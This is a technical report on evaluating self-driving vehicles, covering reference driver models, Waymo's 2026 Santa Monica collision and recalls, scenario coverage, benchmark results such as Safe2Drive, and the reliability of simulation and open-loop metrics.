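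In each case, another vehicle had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' positions from video and removed the braking, so that the volunteer's vehicle continued at a constant speed. They then let each model brake instead.

The threshold model generally braked later than the volunteers had, and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to sideways movement. In the example above, with a 40-metre gap and typical car sizes, a drift of only 0.3 metres per second towards the vehicle is enough to pass its sideways check.

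The sample favours the human drivers because every volunteer had avoided the crash, and an earlier selection had excluded distracted drivers and those who steered away instead of braking. Even a realistic model of a typical driver might therefore crash in a few of these cases. But this bias does not explain why the threshold model generally braked late.

If the reference driver brakes too late, the evaluator will excuse collisions that a careful human would have avoided. If it brakes too early, the standard is stricter than the regulation was meant to be, and a developer who copies it may build a vehicle that often brakes for harmless drifting. An evaluator should run both models and report the scenarios where they disagree.

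UN regulators have not settled on one method. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and would let manufacturers choose how to apply it if they explain their choice.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its system with NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that NIEON's braking increases steadily to a maximum, much as it does in the UN threshold model. Unlike either UN model, NIEON can also steer away.

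The model's response time depends on how the conflict develops. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo fitted the model to human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The fit is a straight line relating response time to ramp-up time, which is roughly how long a first sign of trouble takes to become a clear threat.

For example, suppose the line gives a response time of 0.6 seconds plus 0.7 times the ramp-up time (these are not Waymo's values). The modelled driver then responds after 0.95 seconds if a conflict develops over half a second, and after 2 seconds if it develops over 2 seconds. Lowering the constant from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the driver respond 0.2 seconds sooner in every scenario. Waymo uses this constant to make the test stricter, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of human drivers.

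Waymo then runs its system and the modelled driver through groups of scenarios and compares how many collisions and injury-causing collisions each has. Fitting the response time to human data is an advantage over the UN threshold model, which uses the same 1.15 seconds for every vehicle that cuts in. However, Waymo both builds the modelled driver and chooses how strict it is. An outside evaluator should ask for the model's settings, repeat the comparison with a faster driver, and test the model on near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did.

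The method also covers only how the Waymo vehicle responds to conflicts that someone else starts. It would not count driving past a stopped school bus as a failure, and it does not assess whether the vehicle was going too fast before the conflict began.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the vehicle had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo vehicle, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its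 front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the contact speed at under 6 mph. The company says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A vehicle has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph, so the difference matters for injury.

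A small difference in timing could explain why the modelled human hits at 14 mph and the Waymo vehicle at 6 mph. If both brake at a constant 7 metres per second squared from 17 mph, starting to brake 0.3 seconds later accounts for the difference. Waymo's post does not give the response time or braking level it used.

The comparison starts when the girl came into view, so it assumes the modelled human approached at 17 mph, as the Waymo vehicle did. With constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Waymo's braking reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253. A vehicle that braked equally hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had approached at just under 16 mph (√253 ≈ 15.9).

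The table extends the calculation to other approach speeds. The last column assumes that the modelled human brakes as hard as the Waymo vehicle but starts later. The delay is set so that a 17 mph approach results in contact at 14 mph.

| Approach speed | Contact speed with Waymo's braking distance | Contact speed with the modelled human's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
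| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver who passed the queue at 11 mph would therefore have avoided the girl, even with slower reactions than the Waymo vehicle that hit her. These figures are approximate because real braking takes time to build up. They also understate the benefit of a slower approach, because a slower vehicle travels a shorter distance before it starts to brake.

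Waymo has a reasonable case. Its vehicle was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and a human driving at the limit would probably have hit the girl much harder. If most drivers on that street go faster than 17 mph at drop-off time, the vehicle was more cautious than a typical driver as well as quicker to react. But a careful driver who sees a queue of cars outside a school might slow down more than most, and Waymo's comparison does not address that.

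### What the investigators are examining

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the vehicle was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time with children nearby, a question the comparison with a modelled human leaves out. It also expects to examine how the system should behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what the vehicle did after the impact.

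It is still unclear whether the vehicle obeyed the speed limit throughout. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the vehicle was probably speeding moments earlier. The distances are consistent with this but do not prove it. If the vehicle braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have started braking about 28 feet after leaving the zone, which is enough room to accelerate gently from 15 to 17 mph. A recording of its speed at the end of the zone would show whether it was speeding there.

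NHTSA also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its vehicles recognise children and groups of children, and how often each vehicle has driven through a school zone. Waymo's reply reproduces the questions, but its answers do not appear in the public version. The number of trips through school zones matters for judging risk by class, because one minor injury in 10,000 trips would be far more worrying than one in 10 million. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records include one earlier case of a Waymo vehicle making contact with a child.

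The NTSB intends to determine the probable cause of the crash and issue safety recommendations. It was still investigating every aspect in March, and neither agency appears to have published a finding on the cause since.

### Starting the comparison earlier

An evaluator can test the choice of approach speed by starting the scenario before the hazard is visible. In the Santa Monica case, the test would begin as the vehicle turned into 24th Street, and both the automated vehicle and the reference driver would choose how fast to pass the queue. The UN models, like Waymo's, leave out this choice, because UNECE's simulations take the vehicle's initial speed as given.

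The evaluator then needs a standard for a careful approach speed. One option is to measure how fast drivers with good safety records travel on similar streets at drop-off time, but even these drivers may be used to going too fast there.

Another option is to calculate the highest speed from which the vehicle could stop in time for someone stepping out. In the earlier street scene, the vehicle approached at 30 mph and hit the pedestrian. With the same delay and braking, it would have stopped in time from 27 mph.

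The safe approach speed depends heavily on how close a person might be when they step out. If a child could step out only 3 metres ahead, a vehicle that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared has to travel below 9 mph to stop in time. City traffic would be very slow if vehicles did this past every parked car, so the evaluator has to consider how likely someone is to step out. A school street at drop-off time and the same street at midnight should be separate test scenarios, each with its own limit on approach speed.

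## Building the set of test scenarios and measuring coverage

Pass criteria are useful only if the tests include the situations in which the vehicle fails. An evaluator builds the test set in steps, starting from the ODD and ending with individual runs in which every speed, distance and weather condition has a fixed value.

### From the ODD to a single test

The evaluator first lists everything that can vary within the ODD, such as road types, speed limits, weather, light, other road users and temporary changes like roadworks. The list should also include conditions outside the ODD that can arise during a trip. For example, a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow still needs a test in which snow starts to fall.

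The evaluator then writes logical scenarios, which describe traffic situations with ranges of values. The table below gives a logical scenario for the street scene from the first section, with ten parameters and five values for each.

| Parameter | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Vehicle's speed | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 mph |
| Distance to the pedestrian when she steps out | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 metres |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 metres per second |
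| Pedestrian's height | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 metres |
| Share of her body that the van hides | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% |
| Distance to the oncoming cyclist | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 metres |
| Cyclist's speed | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 metres per second |
| Rain | None, drizzle, light, moderate, heavy |
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, lit street at night, unlit street at night |
| Road grip | Five steps from dry to very slippery |

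Fixing one value in every row gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run or a team can stage on a test track.

The choice of values limits what the tests can find. The vehicle in the original scene needed about 28 metres to react and stop from 30 mph, so it fails at 25 metres and passes at 30 metres. The evaluator should add tests between those two distances to locate the boundary. If the ODD includes 45 mph streets, a table that stops at 30 mph does not cover them.

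### Where scenarios come from

Crash records describe situations that have hurt people, but mostly ones that human drivers got into. They often lack exact speeds and distances, which the evaluator has to reconstruct. Driving logs contain those measurements and show how often each situation occurs, but they include few dangerous events. Expert analysis, such as the STPA method described earlier, can identify a situation that nobody has recorded, if an analyst thinks of it. Generators can produce many scenarios, and some look for the ones that a particular vehicle handles worst, which is part of the search for rare failures.

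In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shekar and Arab (2025) started from an expert hazard analysis and wrote a structured description of each situation, listing the road users, the weather, the event that triggers the hazard and the range of each parameter. A language model turned the descriptions into code for the CARLA simulator. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had valid code, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% contained every required element.

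About 17 of the 200 scenarios did not test what was described. If a generated pedestrian never enters the road, for example, the vehicle passes the test without having to react. An evaluator should check that each scenario produced the intended conflict before counting the result.

### Testing combinations of values

A logical scenario with ten parameters and five values for each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At 30 seconds each, running them all would take one simulator more than nine years, or 1,000 simulators about 3.4 days. A large developer could run them all once, but could not do so for hundreds of logical scenarios after every software change.

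Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests because it requires only that every value of each parameter appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so the evaluator needs at least 25 tests. The true minimum for this table is somewhat higher, because 25 tests can cover every combination for at most six parameters with five values each.

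A pairwise set can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the vehicle hits the pedestrian only when it is driving at 30 mph towards a low sun and the van hides three quarters of her body. The table contains 15,000 three-way combinations. Each test includes 120, so 40 tests cover at most 4,800, or 32%. Covering all of them takes at least 125 tests.

Running each combination once can also miss a failure, because learned models often fail in only some versions of a scene. If the vehicle fails in 30% of runs with small random differences, a single run has a 70% chance of passing. The evaluator needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

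Some combinations cannot occur, such as heavy rain on a dry road, and the evaluator has to remove these without losing valid pairs. Pairwise testing also treats every pair as equally important. An evaluator who knows that speed, distance and visibility determine most pedestrian crashes can test every combination of those three and cover the other parameters in pairs.

### Three ways to measure coverage

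The simplest coverage measures count the parameter values that have been tested. Shekar and Arab divided the ranges of five parameters into bins and calculated the share of each parameter's bins that at least one test had used. Their Scenario Coverage Index is the average of the five shares. After more than 1,000 runs, the index was 1.0, which they took as comprehensive exploration of the parameter space.

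However, nine tests could get the same score, because no parameter has more than nine bins. The bins allow 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can cover at most 6.6% of them. Shekar and Arab also report that their runs covered 87% of the combinations they classed as critical, such as a high speed with little time before a collision. This second figure is more informative, though its usefulness depends on whether they chose the right combinations.

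Other measures count types of scene. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 95 types of conflict from SHRP2, a US study that recorded people's everyday driving. The types include rear-end conflicts, turns across another vehicle's path and departures from the road. The researchers cut camera recordings into scenes of about ten seconds, each with a notable interaction, and people labelled the conflicts. The researchers trained a vision-language model on those labels and used it to produce more labels. They then trained a smaller model, which needs less computation, to predict the labels from data that the vehicle's perception system had already computed.

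This makes it practical to check a large driving log for missing types of conflict. But if the perception system misses a pedestrian, a coverage model that relies on the same data may miss the conflict too. The list describes ways of nearly crashing, so it may also miss a vehicle that drives through a closed lane without coming near anything.

A third approach measures what the tested vehicle does. PhysCov, one of the methods that Yildiz and colleagues review, combines the vehicle's dynamics with its sensor inputs to estimate which part of its surroundings could affect it. Another, parameter coverage, checks whether simulations exercise the variables that matter to the driving system's decisions. Such measures can show that the vehicle braked in the same gentle way on 500 different streets. However, they must be recalculated for each software version and can undervalue a failure. A vehicle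 that never notices a pedestrian drives as it would on an empty street, so a measure based only on its movements would record nothing new.

None of these scores measures how many failures a test set finds. Larger sets usually have higher coverage and find more failures, so the two can rise together merely because of size. An evaluator could control for size by drawing many sets of equal size from a large pool of tests with known failures, then checking whether the sets with higher coverage contain more distinct failures.

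The experiments in earlier sections give only indirect support. The J-turn results are a reason to test combinations of values, and PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones is a reason to vary the structure of scenes, but neither result shows how many failures remain at a given coverage score.

### Estimating what the tests have not yet met

A coverage score applies only to situations on the evaluator's list. The Good-Turing method uses driving data to estimate how often a vehicle will meet a type of situation not yet in the data. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters.

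Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters and 40 types of situation appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. This is because if the evaluator set aside any one encounter, its type would be missing from the other 9,999 only if it had appeared once, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters.

The estimate's margin of error depends partly on how many types appeared exactly twice. If 30 did, the standard error is √(40 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 percentage points, so the true chance is probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

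A small percentage can still mean many new situations. If 3,000 vehicles each drive 100 miles a day and have one encounter every 10 miles, the fleet has 30,000 encounters a day. At 0.4%, about 120 of those would be of a type missing from the original data.

The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the driving in the sample. An evaluator can learn little about autumn storms in Texas from ten thousand encounters in a dry spring in Phoenix. The estimate also does not apply to a designed test set, because the evaluator chose how often each type of situation appears. The result depends on how finely the evaluator divides situations into types, since splitting each type by weather would create more types that appear only once. The list of types also needs to be open-ended, because a labelling system with 95 fixed categories will force a new situation into one of them or leave it out.

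The estimate does not measure how dangerous the unseen situations are. For a rough idea, the evaluator can read through the 40 situations that appeared once and judge how many could have caused serious harm.

### Safe2Drive

A model can score highly on a benchmark because the benchmark contains few of the situations that the model handles badly. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 routes to Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA. Seventy-five routes pass through work zones with layouts based on a state transport authority's guidelines, including merges, detours and exits within the work zone. In 10 routes, pedestrians cross or stand in unexpected places. In the other 15, a vulnerable road user is hidden from view, such as a child behind a bus.

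They tested two released end-to-end models without retraining them. LEAD uses three cameras, lidar and radar. SimLingo, the vision-language model from the earlier discussion of explanations, uses only cameras. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other violations.

LEAD scored 39.95, compared with 94.70 on the original benchmark, and succeeded on 37% of routes instead of 82.10%. SimLingo scored 41.00, compared with 85.07, and succeeded on 48% of routes instead of 67.27%. The towns were in the models' training data, so unfamiliar streets do not explain the results.

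| Type of route | Routes | LEAD's driving score | LEAD: routes with a collision | SimLingo's driving score | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 27 | 33.29 | 34 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 10 | 40.64 | 7 | 55.76 | 5 |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 9 | 69.71 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43 | 41.00 | 45 |

The models did about equally well overall, but SimLingo did worse in work zones and better in the other two groups. Those two groups have only 10 and 15 routes, so a few different outcomes would change the comparison. Work zones make up three quarters of the set, so the overall scores mostly reflect performance there.

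Results also differed by weather, as the numbers of routes with each violation show.

| Violation | Model | Clear day (34 routes) | Foggy dusk (33 routes) | Stormy night (33 routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a fixed object | LEAD | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Hit a fixed object | SimLingo | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Left the lanes of its route | LEAD | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Left the lanes of its route | SimLingo | 6 | 7 | 12 |
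| Became stuck | LEAD | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Became stuck | SimLingo | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Ran a red light | LEAD | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran a red light | SimLingo | 4 | 0 | 2 |

SimLingo hit fixed objects on nearly half of the stormy-night routes, while LEAD did no worse at night than by day. Sahu and colleagues suggest that vehicles may need lidar and radar to perform well in bad weather. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their architecture and training. Training the same model with and without lidar and radar would be a better test.

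The weather groups add up to 100, so each route appears to have been run in only one kind of weather. The stormy-night group may simply have had harder routes for SimLingo. An evaluator could check this by running every route in all three conditions.

The researchers also note that most red-light violations happened in clear daylight, which suggests a problem with decisions rather than visibility, but the counts are too small to rely on. If LEAD's three violations had fallen on routes at random, all three would have been in the clear-day group about 4% of the time. That is weak evidence because the table contains many patterns that someone could pick out after seeing the results.

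*Safe2Drive* also introduces a stricter SafeDriving Score, which penalises drifting out of the lane, hitting work-zone objects and failing to slow before a collision, then multiplies the result by a comfort score. LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. The safety penalties alone reduce LEAD's score from 39.95 to 36.88, and multiplying by its comfort score of 0.321 reduces it to 11.85, so its low final score mainly reflects rough driving.

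In one stormy-night scene, a child ran across the road. LEAD had the child in camera view for 1.2 seconds, alternately braked and accelerated, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for 0.65 seconds and the collision occurred at 35.9 km/h. The UN threshold model, which has a 1.15-second delay before braking, would barely have begun to brake in LEAD's case and would not have braked at all in SimLingo's. Although the model represents a motorway driver, the comparison suggests that approach speed mattered at least as much as late braking.

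The study covers two research models in one simulator and does not establish how well simulated results carry over to real roads. The original benchmark scores come from the models' papers, not from new runs. Because the researchers chose difficult scenes, a 43% collision rate in the test set does not predict the rate on real streets. The results are good evidence that both models had serious weaknesses their earlier scores did not reveal.

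### A flooded road at 40 mph

Waymo's 2026 recalls show how the same problem can arise in a commercial fleet. On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the vehicle away. The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems.

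A test of floodwater detection alone would have missed this failure, because detection worked. A closed-loop test on a slow street would also have missed it if the vehicle stops correctly there. The logical scenario needs to combine water depth with road speed, and the vehicle must stop before the water to pass.

Pairwise testing would have included this combination if both parameters had been in the table with high enough values. The public filing gives no cause and doesn't list the scenarios Waymo had tested. The company may have left out the scene, tested it with too lenient a criterion, or tested a version in which the vehicle happened to stop.

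### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 systems and at least 13 incidents in freeway construction zones. In six of the incidents, on 11 and 19 April, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how vehicles recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

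A set of tests built only from the Phoenix incidents would have contained signs and closed ramps, but not necessarily cones beside an open lane. The Bay Area incidents also had a different cause, which Waymo says was the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A test with cones but no other hazard cannot reveal the first of these faults, so the logical scenario also needs a hazard that gives the vehicle a reason to leave its lane, such as a slow lorry or debris, next to a gap in the cones.

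The software remedy improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made vehicles slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished installing the remedy on 29 June.

More incidents followed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that vehicles entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The recall, numbered 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo filed it on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. We cannot tell from the number of incidents alone whether the software from the June recall helped, because the number of closures the vehicles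 met is not public.

In one of the autumn incidents, on 6 November, a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes. No cone or sign marks the edge of this kind of closure, so the vehicle has to infer it from how the police are driving.

Waymo also filed a recall on the same day concerning junctions where people direct traffic by hand. In the collision that led to the recall, the vehicle had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer. A test in which the officer stays in view would not reveal that problem.

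The table sets out a scenario description that would have contained each case.

| Case | What the logical scenario must vary | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Water depth, speed limit, distance at which the water becomes visible | Stops before water that it cannot safely cross |
| Closed ramp | Type and position of signs, whether the map includes the closure | Stays off the ramp and finds another route |
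| Coned-off lane | Spacing of cones, another hazard in the open lane | Stays out of the closed lane and slows for the hazard |
| Police holding back traffic | Number of police cars, their paths, space on the shoulder | Stays behind them |
| Officer directing traffic | When the view of the officer is blocked, and for how long | Obeys the last signal until it is safe to proceed |

These descriptions are much easier to write after an incident than before. An evaluator can list roadworks, floods and police officers in advance because they are common, but the particular combinations are harder to guess. For each temporary change to the road, the evaluator can at least vary how it is marked, whether the map includes it, and what else the vehicle has to respond to at the same time.

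### When to narrow the operational design domain

Waymo first responded to the flood by narrowing the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions took only hours to put in place, whereas a change to driving behaviour needs development and testing. NHTSA accepted them as an interim remedy but required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

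Narrowing the ODD reduces how often a vehicle meets a situation but does not change how it behaves there. Suppose a fleet meets 20 flooded roads a month and drives into 30% of them, or 6. A restriction that avoids 90% of the encounters reduces this to 0.6 a month, but the vehicles still drive into 30% of the floods they meet. A software change that lowers the failure rate from 30% to 3% also reduces the original 6 to 0.6, and doing both reduces it to 0.06.

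A restriction is reliable when the operator can tell in advance whether the excluded condition is present. A map shows where the freeways are, so keeping vehicles off all of them is straightforward. Temporary closures are harder to avoid because crews can set them up or move them at short notice. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), Waymo narrowed its operations on 6 November to reduce how often its vehicles met freeway closures, but three vehicles drove into coned-off roadworks three days later.

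California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, including that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A complete ban was a reasonable interim remedy after the earlier restriction failed.

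Floods fall somewhere between these two cases. Forecasts and maps of low-lying roads can identify many of the risky times and places, but a blocked drain can cause a flood on any street. CBS News also reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because vehicles were entering flooded streets. If those vehicles entered the water after 20 April, the first restrictions were too narrow or did not cover slower roads.

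An evaluator should test the vehicle's restriction to its operational design domain (ODD) as well as its driving. The tests should include a closure that is missing from the map, a storm that arrives earlier than forecast, and a road that floods after the trip begins. In each case the vehicle has to recognise that it has left its ODD and stop somewhere safe.

Keeping vehicles off freeways moves their trips onto city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. The evaluator needs to estimate the added harm there before concluding that the restriction makes the fleet safer overall.

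## Simulation, and how to tell whether its results can be trusted

Developers run most test scenarios in simulation, because staging thousands of storms, roadworks and hidden pedestrians on real streets would be slow and dangerous. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of simulated driving, far more than its fleet has driven on real roads. A pass in simulation is useful evidence only if the vehicle would also have passed on the road, which depends on how the simulator produces the traffic, the sensor data and the vehicle's own motion.

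### Replaying recorded traffic

In log replay, the simulator moves every other road user along the path they took in a recorded drive, while new software controls the test vehicle. The speeds and gaps come from real traffic, but the other road users cannot react if the new software drives differently from the recorded vehicle.

Suppose the recorded vehicle passed the delivery van at 30 mph with a car 12 metres behind it. The new software is more cautious and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In the replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the test vehicle two seconds later, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also hide failures. If a merging driver slowed down for the recorded vehicle, that driver slows down again in the replay, even if the new software hesitates so long that a real driver would have pulled in front of it.

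Log replay is most reliable while the new software stays close to the recorded path. An evaluator can measure how far the vehicle has strayed from that path and discard any results beyond a set limit.

### Traffic that reacts

Other simulators use traffic agents, which are programs that choose how each road user moves. Some agents follow a formula, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. Such a car never gets distracted, so a test vehicle may cut in too closely without causing a crash. Agents fitted to recorded driving behave more like real drivers, but they seldom do the unusual things that an evaluator wants to test, such as running a red light.

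Reactions also make a scenario harder to control. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a left turn across an oncoming car. If the tested vehicle approaches more slowly than expected, the oncoming car has already passed, and the vehicle never has to judge the gap. The paper's orchestrator checks at each step whether the conflict can still happen. If it can't, the orchestrator changes a car's speed or route, or gives its role to another car in a better position.

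The study compared four ways of controlling traffic in six kinds of scenario, each with three stages that all have to occur. With two rule-based test drivers not used for tuning, the orchestrator completed every stage in all six. A fixed-script tool completed an average of only one stage in the red-light, left-turn and cut-in scenarios. Learned traffic agents averaged between 1 and 2.5 stages.

Orchestrated traffic helps find failures but cannot show how often they would happen on the road, because the other cars adjust their driving to create conflicts. Some of these conflicts may also be unavoidable. The orchestrator can leave more time before a collision, and when it did, PlanT 2.0, the planner from the earlier shortcut experiments, succeeded more often in a left turn.

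### Rendered and reconstructed sensor data

A simulator that gives the planner the exact position of every object does not test perception. To include perception, an evaluator can add a perception error model, which a later section covers, or generate sensor data and run the perception software on it.

CARLA draws its scenes from 3D models, as a video game does. The evaluator controls every detail, but the streets are simpler and tidier than real ones. This limitation also applies to the *Safe2Drive* results.

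Reconstruction simulators start from a real drive instead. In 3D Gaussian splatting, software fits many small, semi-transparent blobs of colour to the camera images, then renders them from new positions. Waymo notes that the rendered images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original, because the recording lacks the views needed. In the street scene, for example, the cameras may never have captured the pavement behind the van.

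One way to check a reconstruction is to replay the recorded human drive in it. In the turning tests by Gao and colleagues, the human drives passed on most turns, so simulator errors probably explain only a small part of the models' failures. The check is weaker when a model drifts off the recorded route, because the images get worse there.

An evaluator can also change only the renderer. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, runs the renderer, the driving policy and the physics as separate services. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) used this design to replace AlpaSim's reconstruction renderer with a learned world model. If a driving policy passes a scenario with one renderer and fails it with the other, the difference in images may have caused the difference in results, and the evaluator should repeat the scenario on a track.

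### Testing the vehicle's own hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the vehicle's own computer to a simulator, which sends it sensor signals in real time and receives its steering and braking commands. This can reveal delays that a software-only simulation leaves out. Suppose the software-only simulation assumes that the computer responds in 0.1 seconds, but it needs 0.25 seconds when every camera is active. At 30 mph, the vehicle would travel 2 metres farther before braking than the simulation predicts.

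Timing can affect perception as well. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a released driving model that stores past frames in memory. Its score for detecting vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.481 when it stored a frame every half second but 0.420 when it stored every frame. A simulator that delivers frames at the wrong rate could therefore make a model look worse than it is.

Engineers can also drive a real car on an empty track while the simulator supplies virtual traffic, so that the tyres and brakes are real. These tests run in real time, so one rig needs about 83 hours for 10,000 scenarios of 30 seconds each. If the simulator sends its signals directly to the computer, the test skips the lenses and cannot reveal problems with dirt or glare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, cites separate methods for checking how reliable such rigs are, since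 the equipment can add its own delays.

### Why open-loop scores mislead

Open-loop tests avoid having to simulate how other road users react, but the average error between a model's planned trajectory and the recorded one is a poor measure of how well the model drives.

Suppose two models each plan a heading that is wrong by 1 degree. One model's error switches between left and right every second, while the other's is always to the left. Their errors have the same average size. At 30 mph, the first vehicle strays by at most 23 centimetres, while the second is 1.2 metres off course after five seconds.

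In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of models to steer in the CARLA simulator and compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with how well it drove in the simulator. The two were only weakly related, and models with identical errors could drive very differently. Adding images from side-facing cameras, which show the road as it would look to a vehicle pointing the wrong way, made error on recorded drives a better predictor of driving in the simulator. Better error measures also helped, raising the correlation by more than 60% over the usual squared error.

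A model can even score well without camera images. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined nuScenes, a set of recorded drives often used for open-loop tests. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, which received only the vehicle's speed, acceleration, heading and route command. The table compares it with two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed.

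| Planner | Average distance from the human path | Predicted collisions | Plans that hit a road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight ahead at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

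The network without cameras did about as well as the full systems on distance and collisions, partly because vehicles are driving straight in 73.9% of the data. The researchers introduced the road-boundary measure in the last column, which revealed some of the difference between them. When they gave VAD blank images, its perception failed completely but its planning scores barely changed. When they gave it a false speed of 100 metres per second, its plans became wildly unrealistic. VAD was relying heavily on the vehicle's own motion, much like the models with the copycat problem described earlier.

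### Benchmarks in use by 2026

Newer benchmarks either let the model drive or judge its plan by safety instead of distance from a human path. Bench2Drive, the benchmark that *Safe2Drive* extends, has 220 short routes with reacting traffic. NAVSIM is a hybrid that checks a four-second plan against recorded traffic and calculates:

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) ÷ 12

N drops to 0 for an at-fault collision, and D drops to 0 if the plan leaves the drivable area. T measures the plan's time margin before a collision, C measures comfort, and P measures progress. A plan with zero for progress and full marks for everything else would still score 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58.

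Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores for the same models. Distance from the human path predicted closed-loop driving poorly across seven models. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the scores in their table give −0.14, and neither value is statistically significant. The NAVSIM score was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

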